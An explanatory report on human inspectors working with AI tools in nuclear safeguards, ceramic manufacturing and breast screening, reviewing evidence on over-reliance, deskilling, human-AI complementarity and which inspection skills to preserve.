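# Human inspectors working with AI: assistance, over-reliance, and how to test whether expertise is preserved

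## What do inspectors do, and where does AI enter the work?

Inspection means examining objects, images or records for defects, threats or discrepancies. Airport screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of baggage, welding inspectors look for cracks in radiographs of joints, radiologists look for tumours in mammograms, and nuclear inspectors check casks, seals and ledgers to find undeclared items. Most of what they examine contains none of these targets. In recent years inspectors have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine-learning software that marks suspicious areas, ranks items by how likely they are to contain a target, or reads serial numbers. A person then decides what to do. This help may let inspectors find more targets, but it may also make them worse at finding targets on their own. A study that measures only how many targets they find with AI cannot detect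 that decline.

### The steps of an inspection

Nuclear safeguards are a good first example because researchers have documented the inspector's job step by step. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. After measuring what is in a container, inspectors close it with a metal cup seal, a numbered cap on a wire that shows signs of tampering if anyone opens it. *Inspecta Annual Technical Report* (Smartt, Coram and colleagues, 2022) describes a later visit. Facility staff escort the inspector to the store, where the inspector finds the seals, compares each seal and container number with a paper list, and ticks off the matches. The inspector also examines each seal and its wire for tampering and tugs on both to check that they are attached. Inspectors cannot fully verify a metal seal on site, so a statistical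 algorithm selects a small set to be removed and examined at headquarters.

That visit contains five steps, and so does most inspection: prepare, search, decide, record, follow up. Training adds something different at each.

To prepare, an inspector needs to know what should be there and which instrument will show it. According to *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program* (Summerscales, 2026), every new IAEA inspector since 1980 has had to take a two-week course at Los Alamos within their first year. The course covers nondestructive assay, which means measuring nuclear material without damaging the item.

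Searching for flaws is the part of the job that outsiders picture. An expert knows where cracks tend to start and has seen so much normal variation that it no longer distracts them. This takes a long time to learn. Inspectors at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that makes ceramic components for nuclear weapons, look for tiny flaws through a microscope. A new operator there needs one to two years of training, according to the laboratory's *AI's eyes to help with component inspections*.

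Then the inspector has to decide whether what they found is a target. In the opinion piece *AI and the Inspector's Eye*, Pepper (2026), a veteran welding inspector, imagines an AI that flags an irregularity on an offshore platform, and an inspector who recognises it as early sunlight on moisture in a drainage hole. Though hypothetical, the case illustrates how expertise at this step adds knowledge of the structure and its surroundings that the image alone doesn't contain.

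Recording needs care because a wrong digit can undo a correct observation. Following up requires judgement again, since someone must decide whether to scrap the part, remeasure it or ask the plant operator for an explanation. AI usually takes over only one or two of these steps, so the skills that go unpractised depend on which steps it takes over.

### When the other side may be lying

Verification differs from inspection in general because it tests whether another party's declaration is true, when that party may have reason to deceive. Safeguards inspectors at a nuclear store have to consider that something may have been hidden on purpose, which inspectors checking ceramic parts for cracks don't need to do.

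Suppose a state declares sixty sealed containers in one building. The inspector checks the declaration by counting the containers, matching their numbers to the list, examining the seals and measuring some of the contents. The declaration can still be false even if every number matches. Someone may have opened a container and closed it with a counterfeit seal, or may be keeping a sixty-first container in an undeclared building. A good inspector therefore also looks for things that are not on any list, such as a new doorway or fresh scrape marks on the floor.

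Most of the evidence on people working with AI comes from medicine and manufacturing, where no one is trying to hide the target. It applies fairly well to the visual part of an inspector's job, finding an odd shape in an image, but much less to settings where an opponent may study the tool and make the target look ordinary. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes one version of this problem, in which a state could use AI to forge satellite images to hide its own activities or incriminate somebody else.

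The volume of this work has grown faster than inspectors' time inside facilities, which explains much of the interest in AI. In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also acquired more than 2,800 satellite images that year, compared with the 1,768 that Parada and colleagues report for 2023.

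### Misses, false alarms and rare targets

A false negative is a target that the inspector missed, and a false positive is a harmless item that the inspector flagged. The hit rate is the share of targets found. How many errors of each kind occur in practice depends heavily on prevalence, the share of inspected items that contain a target.

Jesse Adamczyk, the engineer who leads Sandia's AI project for ceramic inspection, estimates in *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026) that manual visual inspection across industry is roughly 80% effective. He gave the figure in an interview, and the article cites no study to support it. Some defects in Sandia's ceramics, such as inclusions of foreign material, occur in one part in a thousand or fewer. If we read the 80% as a hit rate and assume that inspectors wrongly flag 2% of sound parts, then in a batch of 10,000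 parts with ten such defects, they would find eight defects, miss two, and flag about 200 good parts. Only about one flag in 26 would be correct. A second look would reveal the false alarms, but the two misses would stay hidden until a component failed, so inspectors get almost no feedback on the error that matters most.

In laboratory experiments on visual search, people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare than when they are common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It seems to occur because, after a long run of empty images, people give up on each new one sooner and want more evidence before they flag anything. The second change is a shift in their decision criterion, not in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. A test in which half the items contain a target will therefore tend to overstate the share of targets that the same inspectors find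 at work.

Rare defects are hard for the AI too, since its developers have few examples to train and check it on. Adamczyk's team sometimes makes its own examples by hitting a part with a hammer or putting marks on it. It is an open question whether these parts resemble naturally flawed ones closely enough. So the inspector and the AI may both be least reliable on rare defects, where it matters most that one catches the other's mistakes.

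### Four forms of assistance

The term "AI-assisted inspection" refers to at least four arrangements, which leave the inspector with quite different jobs.

The first is sorting, in which the AI determines which items a person examines, or in what order. The obvious use is surveillance video. Cameras in nuclear installations record what happens between visits, and inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority, review the footage in Luxembourg. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has built them a tool that picks out the periods when something relevant may have happened. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Facilities differ too much for one general model, so each camera and each area of interest gets its own. A vision network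 already trained on other images turns each frame into a set of features, and a small classifier labels the frame as relevant or not. To save labelling effort, the system uses active learning, in which the software selects the images whose labels would help it most.

The tool cut the events for focused manual review from 700 to 11 in one six-month period, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The developer claims that the tool still catches everything that matters, but its explainer gives no miss rate. That rate is important because if a diversion of material is among the other 689 events, an inspector who looks only at the 11 cannot correct the AI, however skilled the inspector is.

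Marking locations changes the inspector's work less, in principle, because the whole image stays in view and the AI only adds a box or a coloured overlay. Sandia's new workflow for ceramic parts mainly marks locations but also does some sorting. Optical cameras record the surface and acoustic imaging records the inside. The software cuts each image into small patches, compares them with patterns it learned from earlier parts and highlights whatever looks unusual. The operator sees the raw image beside the highlighted one on a web page and can confirm the finding, override it or label it, for instance as a crack. If neither the operator nor the AI can tell what an anomaly is, the part goes to manual examination or engineering review. Sandia also plans to scan the ceramic blanks, called billets, so that it can discard flawed ones before paying to machine them into parts.

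The web page lists findings by anomaly score, with the most likely defects first, and Buntz reports that an inspector can pass or reject a part right after looking at the top-ranked finding. This is harmless when the inspector rejects the part, since one crack is enough. But if the inspector dismisses the top finding and passes the part, nobody examines a defect that the AI scored low. Adamczyk says in the Sandia release that "if there's a defect AI misses, the operator will catch it." That is a prediction about human behaviour, and other researchers at Sandia have run experiments on how people respond to AI errors.

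In a third arrangement, the AI gives a second opinion. The expert examines the material as before, the software assesses it independently, and someone compares the two assessments. Parada and colleagues propose this for satellite images and for validating other safeguards information. The arrangement saves little labour, because the expert still does all of the work, but it could catch errors that the expert would have missed alone.

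Finally, the AI can carry out a sub-task and leave the judgement to the person. Sandia began developing Inspecta, a digital assistant for safeguards inspectors, by asking which sub-tasks it should do. The developers listed what inspectors do in the field, read IAEA planning documents and interviewed eight people who were former IAEA inspectors or experts in running nuclear facilities and controlling nuclear material. They asked which tasks were most difficult or tedious, which were most prone to human error, and which inspectors might trust a machine to do. *Hey Inspecta!* (Smartt, Gastelum and colleagues, 2021) lists the answers that more than one person gave, including reviewing surveillance footage, checking seals and serial numbers, auditing records, copying down information and combining results from many separate activities.

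The interviewees' description of spent fuel verification shows what "tedious" means here. One inspector stands on a bridge over the cooling pool, looks through a viewing device for the faint glow that spent fuel gives off in water, and reads the result aloud to a second inspector, who writes it on a map. Their eyes tire, the task repeats for hours, and it is hard to write on paper in protective clothing while bent over a pool. Some of these complaints concern clerical work that nobody would miss, but others concern the viewing itself, which is how inspectors practice their visual skills. Eight interviews are enough to choose a first project, but not to estimate how often any of these errors occurs.

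The team chose seals, partly because other programmes were already working on surveillance video and spent fuel, and partly because drums with seals are easier to set up in a laboratory than a fuel pool. *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Robotics to Support International Nuclear Safeguards* (Smartt, Dorawa and colleagues, 2024) describes the prototype, an app that runs on an ordinary smartphone without a network connection, since nuclear facilities often forbid or block one. Before the visit, the inspector scans in the list of seals and containers. In the storage area, a spoken command opens the camera. The software finds and reads the seal and container numbers in the picture, matches them to the list and marks those items as examined. The inspector still has to look for tampering and pull on the wire.

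This division of labour could change. The same team is training a four-legged robot to find a drum, line up its camera with the seal and send the number to the phone. In 2022 the developers also sketched a fully automated version in which the software would look for signs of tampering. Recognising a seal that someone has opened and closed again takes expertise worth protecting, unlike reading a number off a cap.

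### What is in service by late 2026

Much less of this is in daily use than the number of publications might suggest. The Euratom video tool is the furthest along of the tools above, and inspectors were rolling it out across EU installations in May 2026. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* summarises a workshop that brought 30 outside experts to Vienna in January 2025. It says AI was already making the agency more effective and efficient at reviewing surveillance footage and at finding and prioritising relevant material in open sources such as news and scientific papers, but it gives no measurements for either. It also says that AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors and cannot recommend safeguards conclusions.

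Sandia scheduled the ceramic workflow to start by early autumn 2026. The published descriptions date from before that, so the promised hit rate above 99% and the cut in inspection time from about an hour per part to minutes are goals. Inspecta is a prototype. Its developers have tested the robot on drums in a simulated inspection site. In *Inspecta Technical Report*, which covers work up to 2024, Smartt, Elliott and colleagues still describe the assistant as something Sandia is creating.

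Published accounts describe only experimental uses of general vision-language models in safeguards. These models take in pictures and text together and can answer a typed request such as "find frames with a yellow cask". The Vienna workshop listed them among the ideas to explore, for example to spot unexpected movements in surveillance video. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) took a set of such tools to a training exercise, ran the collected images through them overnight and showed the results on the last day. Participants liked being able to search by typing, which is encouraging for the designers but does not show how accurate the tools are.

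The IAEA plans to use more AI. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) announces an initiative to identify uses for AI and deploy it, and lists AI analysis tools and staff knowledge of AI among the 17 capabilities for which the agency most needs outside support. An inspectorate at this stage can still measure how well its staff perform before they use the tools, but it can't collect that baseline once everyone has worked with them for a year.

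### Three ways in which help can do harm

Over-reliance means accepting the AI's output when the inspector's own examination would have shown it to be wrong. Deskilling is a lasting decline in an already skilled inspector's unaided performance, meaning how well they do with the AI switched off. Failure to acquire skill means that a trainee never becomes competent because the AI did the work that would have taught them.

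Each of these three problems needs its own test. A tester can detect over-reliance only while the inspector is using the AI, and only on items where the AI's output is known to be wrong. The tester must also know what the inspector would have found alone, because missing a flaw that is too faint for anyone to see is not a sign of over-reliance. To detect deskilling, the tester must compare the same people's unaided performance before and after a long period of AI use. Trainees have no earlier skill level to compare against, so the tester must compare their unaided performance with that of people who learned without the AI, or with a fixed standard of competence.

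Sandia's production floor could eventually have all three problems. Operators there spent up to two years learning to find flaws under a microscope, while Adamczyk estimates that newcomers to the AI workflow will need about a week of training. Suppose a veteran and a newcomer take the same test without the AI and get the same poor score. The veteran may have lost the skill and the newcomer may never have had it, but an examiner couldn't distinguish these cases from the score alone. Another veteran might pass the test easily but still accept a cracked part when working with the AI because it didn't highlight the crack.

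## Should AI assist inspectors or replace them?

An inspectorate needs to worry about a fading skill only if it still has a use for it. If software found cracked parts more reliably than any person, and a person's help did not improve its results, there would be little point in keeping operators in practice at the microscope. Experiments can measure what people add to a good AI if they compare the AI working alone with the AI and a person working together.

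### When a team beats both of its members

Researchers call a human and an AI complementary when they perform better together than either does alone. Some call this synergy. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity in terms of loss, which measures how far a set of answers is from the truth. The team's loss must be lower than both the human's and the AI's. The definition applies to one task and one set of items, so an inspector and a tool can be complementary on common defects but not on rare ones.

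Many studies test only whether a human-AI team beats the human alone, which is easier than beating the better of the two working alone. Suppose an inspector classifies 80% of test items correctly, the AI 90%, and the inspector working with the AI 86%. A study that compared the inspector with and without the AI would correctly report a gain of six percentage points, but the AI alone would have scored four points higher than the team. If accuracy on those items were all that mattered, the inspectorate should use the AI alone.

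*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts cases by whether the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. If the human and the AI always keep an answer they agree on, the team can differ from the AI only where the human overrides it. The team's accuracy minus the AI's accuracy then equals the share of items with a correct override minus the share with a wrong one, so the team beats the AI only if overrides are right more often than wrong. In the invented example, the inspector might override the AI on ten items in every hundred, rightly on three and wrongly on seven, which would account for the four points lost.

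This arithmetic gives equal weight to a missed crack and a false alarm, but in inspection the two are rarely equally bad. If one part in a thousand is defective, a tool that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. A study of inspectors should therefore weight misses more heavily, or compare hit rates at the same false-alarm rate.

### What the experiments found

The standard reference is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, human-AI teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95%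 confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines opposite results, depending on whether humans or the AI performed better alone. When humans outperformed the AI, the team did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed humans, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. One experiment in their collection fits this explanation well because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the team did worse than the AI alone, but they were good at classifying birds, and the team did better than either alone.

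Much of this evidence comes from settings unlike inspection. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or crowdworkers. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned the human and the AI separate sub-tasks in advance. The negative result therefore applies mainly to people deciding whether to follow an AI's advice, and much less to a division of labour like the one in Sandia's seal-checking app.

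A much larger follow-up to the 2024 analysis still found the penalty. There had been some reason to expect it to fade, because the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. For the follow-up, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Teams again beat humans alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Results were better in experiments that split the work into sub-tasks, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

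The follow-up has two weaknesses here. It checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, and by design it excludes the non-generative software that marks suspicious areas in most inspection tools. It also notes that its estimates do not establish what happens to people's skills over time.

Some individual results are more telling than the averages:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Source |
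|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Diagnosing knee lesions on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | Campagner and colleagues |
| Diagnosing colorectal lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | Campagner and colleagues |

The medical rows come from seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed. In three of them, clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI alone, and the team of clinicians and AI was more accurate than either. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than both the clinicians and the team. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

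Their own counts suggest instead that the clinicians rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them. In the knee study, 12 radiologists gave their reading, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they ended with the right answer 202 times out of 223. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they ended with the wrong answer 238 times out of 284, so they resisted good advice almost as firmly as bad. In the other three failures, the clinicians likewise kept about 85% of their correct answers and turned down most of the correct advice. The AI's output in all four studies was simulated, which may have affected how far clinicians trusted it. Still, these clinicians needed to recognize when their own reading was the weaker one, as well as be skilled at reading images.

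### Breast screening with fewer human readings

All of this evidence concerns scores on test items. The best evidence on what happens when AI takes over part of the examination in a working service comes from Sweden, where two radiologists read each mammogram in standard screening. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score, used the score to send it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

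The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews its three main analyses. With AI support, radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower, and they detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

Higher detection does not rule out missed cancers, so the trial followed the women and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of the last scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20% in advance, so the upper end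 of the confidence interval had to stay below 1.20. The trial met this criterion with an interval of 0.65 to 1.18, though its data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity, the medical term for the hit rate, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The interval-cancer rates did not differ reliably, so most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers that radiologists found at screening, some of which might never have harmed anyone. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

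The MASAI trial is good evidence that software can take over much of a second reader's work. It did not test whether software can replace the first reader, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. It also had no group in which AI read alone, so it cannot show that a radiologist and AI together do better than either alone. The researchers did not report how well the radiologists read without AI after working with it.

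MASAI's result applies better to other breast screening programmes than to nuclear safeguards or factories. Screening programmes learn about many of the cancers they miss, because the women fall ill and registries record it. A nuclear inspectorate has no comparable record of the diversions it overlooked. An inspectorate that copied MASAI's division of labour would save time but lack the feedback that made the change safe to try.

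### The case for replacement

The first argument for going further than MASAI is the shortage of radiologists. In Germany's screening programme, radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, and screening programmes already lack radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. New guidelines that extend screening to more age groups will add to the workload. Unlike software, people tire under these conditions. The time experts spend confirming that images show no cancer also leaves them less time for the cases that need an expert.

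Some services already make individual decisions without an expert. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. In 900 patients, the software reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% with no specialist checking its output at the point of care. In a clinic without an eye specialist, the alternative may be no examination at all, so it would be wrong to judge the software against the best available specialist.

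Adding human review as a precaution can also lower accuracy. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases. They scored 74% without the language model GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference well within chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a case like this, a reviewer adds expense and makes the result worse. However, this was a single trial, and diagnosing written cases is very different from searching an image for a crack.

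In image reading, AI's advantage over people depends on how researchers test it. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists on nine sets of test images. But a review it also cites found that AI performed about as well as people when researchers compared it with past readings from ordinary screening. An inspectorate should compare AI with its inspectors' past results from ordinary work before it dismisses any of them.

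A different argument for replacing inspectors is that they sometimes cannot get access, which leaves a choice between remote monitoring and none. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, ran out in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, propose keeping the treaty's limits and checking them by satellite. Each side would cooperate by opening chosen missile silos when a satellite passes, painting identifying codes on bombers, and uncovering the front of a missile so that analysts could count the re-entry vehicles, the casings that hold warheads.

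AI would do much of the routine monitoring. Radar satellites can observe an air base through cloud and at night, and an algorithm would detect, classify and count the bombers in the images. When the sky cleared, the system would point a sharper optical camera at the aircraft so that "remote inspectors" could read the codes. At warhead stores, software would compare successive radar images and alert an analyst to small changes in the ground. The host could also cover the access roads with compacted sand, or lay chains across them, so that passing trucks left a visible trace.

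Morić and Korda acknowledge that their scheme would at first be less likely to detect cheating than one with visits. It could not show whether a re-entry vehicle held a warhead or was a decoy, and it could miss violations involving only a few weapons. They reply that large build-ups would be hard to hide and that on-site inspections rarely uncover direct violations. This seems a strong case for doing without visits when a state refuses them, but a much weaker one for doing without inspectors. The scheme still depends on people who can interpret what the satellites record, and Morić and Korda hope that visits will eventually resume.

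States other than Russia share this reluctance. They may worry that inspectors will see commercial designs or classified information about conventional weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) gives the example of Parchin, an Iranian military complex where the IAEA's request for access became highly contentious for this reason.

### What trained people are still for

**Independent errors.** An inspector can catch what the AI misses only if the two tend to miss different things. Suppose the inspector misses 20% of targets and the AI misses 10%. If their errors are unrelated, only 2% of targets get past both. If everything the AI misses is also too faint for the inspector, 10% get past both, and the inspector adds nothing to the hit rate. Breast screening provides some evidence that the errors differ. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one commercial system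 correctly classifies about half of interval cancers, so it flags many images that radiologists had passed.

This reason requires inspectors to keep the whole skill of searching an image and judging what they find, and to use it before the AI's marks steer their attention. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which the same article describes, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any image above a set risk score went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected it. The reason fails when the inspector and the AI find the same items hard. It can also fail when they find different items hard, because their false alarms add up. If each wrongly flags 2% of sound items and the errors are unrelated, almost 4% of sound items need a second look.

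One experiment gives little support to the common assumption that humans will cope when the AI meets something unlike its training data. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tested human-AI teams on unfamiliar examples in three difficult tasks and found that they did no better than the AI alone. This result may not apply to inspectors, because none of the tasks was inspection and a veteran welding inspector knows far more about welds than a participant knows about a task learned that day.

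The veteran needs a deep knowledge of normal variation and its causes, like that of Pepper's imagined inspector who recognised sunlight on moisture. Pattern recognition alone is not enough when the pattern is new to both the AI and the person. A newcomer who has seen only the items the AI highlighted may not know what is ordinary, in which case human review offers no protection against novelty.

In verification, the inspected state can study the AI tool and try to deceive it. Morić and Korda mention inflatable objects or coverings that could make an empty silo look loaded or a loaded one look empty. A state could also try to load missiles while no satellite is overhead. An analyst who knows how loading works can look for evidence beyond the image of the silo. Loading one large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, according to a US estimate from 2000, and requires cranes and support vehicles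 that satellites can see. Analysts therefore need to preserve their knowledge of how the other side's facilities operate and their habit of asking what should be there but isn't.

Trained people can also make mistakes. The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections* recounts how Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, showed the UN Security Council images of supposed decontamination trucks at a presumed Iraqi chemical weapons site in February 2003. After the invasion, investigators found no active chemical weapons programme. Human interpretation adds least when the images cannot settle the question, as with decoy warheads seen from orbit. The useful skill is then examining the object on site. Where there is no opponent, as in Sandia's ceramics plant, deception is not a reason to keep human expertise.

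If a phone breaks or a facility refuses to let the device in, the inspector has to do the whole job by hand at working speed, including clerical steps that would otherwise be safe to forget. Such an outage matters less when the work can wait. Euratom's reviewers can return to recorded video the next day, but an inspector with one afternoon in a store full of sealed drums can't postpone the work. Covering an outage also takes enough skilled people. A clinic that used AI to cut its reading workload by 44%, then cut its staff to match, would not be able to go back to double reading during a long outage, however good its remaining radiologists were.

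An inspectorate that suspects a state of cheating has to persuade other governments, and the accused state will contest the finding. The Federation of American Scientists notes that political support has been vital to safeguards because they are so intrusive. States could easily dismiss an anomaly score from software that nobody outside the inspectorate can examine. An inspector therefore has to be able to rebuild the finding from the raw images and measurements, explain it and answer objections, rather than just repeat the software's score.

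But states do accept evidence from machines. Under New START, inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear, because both sides had approved the equipment beforehand. The inspectors had to rely on the detectors, since people can't sense neutrons. A neural network is harder to examine than a neutron detector, but if the parties agreed on how to test the network, this objection to relying on AI would be much weaker.

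**Legal responsibility.** Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. These duties do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the European Commission proposed to postpone, and the amending law is now in force.

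Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the start date for the Act's high-risk rules has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as law enforcement and border control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for Annex I, which covers products under existing EU safety law, including medical devices. A tool that marks cracks in factory parts is not high-risk merely because it is used for inspection.

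Article 14 requires overseers to be able to interpret and overrule the software, but it sets no minimum for their unaided performance. A company might argue that its overseers comply even if they could not find a tumour themselves, although it is hard to see how they would know when to overrule a reading they could not have made. The law may also not be a lasting reason to keep experts, since lawmakers can change their views and regulators can authorise software to work without a specialist. Naming a responsible person does not raise the hit rate if that person signs off the software's results without checking them.

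### Choosing the skills to preserve

An inspectorate can decide whether AI should assist or replace inspectors by considering what would happen if the AI got each step of an inspection wrong. It should preserve the human skill for a step if an error there could do serious harm, no cheaper check would catch the error in time, and people with the skill would prevent more harm by overriding the AI than they would cause.

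By this test, inspectors don't need to preserve the skill of reading seal numbers, since a second scan against the list will catch most mistakes. The ability to recognise a reclosed seal is worth preserving, because headquarters would catch few of those that the inspector missed. Software can count the bombers in satellite images, but someone should still be able to tell whether unusual traffic at a missile base is maintenance or loading. For Euratom's video, the skill worth preserving is reviewing footage that the software did not select, provided that inspectors sometimes do it.

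The number of people who need a skill depends on the reason for keeping it. A few specialists may be enough to defend a finding before other governments. If the inspectorate counts on human errors being independent of the AI's, everyone who reviews the AI's output needs to be able to search without it.

The inspectorate should measure whether overrides do more good than harm by testing the human, the AI and the team on the same items, including enough that the AI gets wrong. A simple count of right and wrong overrides can mislead. An inspector who flags a sound container that the AI passed makes the team check it again, but one who dismisses a correct alarm may let a diversion through. The inspectorate should therefore count these two kinds of override separately, and may find that its inspectors are worth keeping for only one of them.

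## Why do inspectors miss what the AI misses?

An inspector who works with an accurate AI tool soon learns that images without an AI mark almost never contain a target. Searching those images carefully takes as long as before but rarely finds anything, so the inspector searches a little less each time and eventually misses an unmarked target they would have found working alone. This can happen even to diligent inspectors who know the AI can be wrong, because nearly all their experience with a good tool is of it being right.

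Relying on the AI's marks is tempting because it saves time, and a standard model of visual search shows how much. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues assume that a person checks objects one at a time. Finding the target then takes *a* + *nT*/2 seconds on average, where *n* is the number of other objects, *T* is the time to check and dismiss one of them, and *a* is the time to confirm the target and respond. The *nT* term is halved because people find the target, on average, about halfway through. A correct mark cuts the time to *a* + *T*. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people looked for an object in a room, and one type of cue shortened the search from 10 seconds to 5.

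If there is no target, the inspector has to check all *n* objects, which takes about *nT* seconds at *T* seconds per object. When the AI marks nothing, this search is shorter only if the inspector takes the missing mark to mean there is no target.

Inspectors catch the AI's false positives much more easily than its misses. An inspector can discover a false positive by examining the object the AI marked, but to find a target the AI left unmarked, the inspector has to search the whole image, with nothing to suggest that it needs more care than the hundreds before it.

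A good tool also makes targets rarer in the images that the inspector has to search alone, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Suppose one part in a thousand is cracked and the AI marks nine cracks in ten. Cracks are then about ten times rarer among the unmarked parts, at one in 10,000.

### The letter-search experiments

Adamczyk, the engineer behind Sandia's ceramics project, predicts that operators will catch the defects his AI misses. His colleagues at Sandia have tested how well people do this in a simpler task. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with about 1,400 participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs.

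Each image showed ten grey letters on a cloudy grey background. Participants had to search the image and say whether one of the letters was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar, which required no special knowledge. This target appeared in 60% of the images, and all the other letters had off-centre crossbars.

In four of the experiments, some images also had a blue box around one letter. The researchers placed these boxes themselves but told participants that an algorithm had drawn them and might sometimes be wrong. This let the researchers control how often and how the "AI" erred. It could box a wrong letter, leave a target unmarked, or do both in the same image. A real AI tends to fail on unusual or faint targets, so its errors would have been hard to separate from the difficulty of the images. For the same reason, inspectors may find a real AI's misses harder to spot than these.

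*Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, reports that people without the aid judged 79% of the images correctly. They were right on 90% of images without a target and 72% of images with one. The 2024 article reports 80% correct overall and about 74% of targets found.

With an aid that was right only half the time, people judged 87% of images correctly, and with a 95%-accurate aid they reached 97%. Gastelum and colleagues conclude that developers should release a moderately accurate tool instead of waiting for small improvements. The evidence for the least accurate aids is somewhat weaker, because most people who did the unaided task had no special qualification and many answered at random. For the next experiment, the researchers hired only workers with Amazon's "master" qualification, which Amazon gives to workers with consistently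 good records, so some of the 50%-accurate aid's seven-point gain over the unaided task may come from better workers. Later experiments went back to people without the qualification but tested no aid below 70% accuracy.

The table shows results from Matzen and colleagues for workers with and without the qualification. The aided groups saw the same sets of images. The figures for workers without the qualification come from the version of the task that gave all images equal importance.

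| Workers | Aid's accuracy | Images judged correctly | False marks rejected | Unmarked targets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No qualification | No aid | 80% | – | 74% (all targets) |
| Master | 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| Master | 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| Master | 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |
| No qualification | 70% | 83% | 41% | 28% |
| No qualification | 80% | 87% | 33% | 20% |
| No qualification | 90% | 92% | 55% | 30% |

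People miss about a quarter of the targets without any aid, so not every missed target in the last column is a case of over-reliance. Detection fell by only about seven percentage points for master workers with the 80%-accurate aid, but by far more for workers without the qualification. Across all conditions in the last three experiments, workers without the qualification found between 19% and 51% of unmarked targets, usually less than half.

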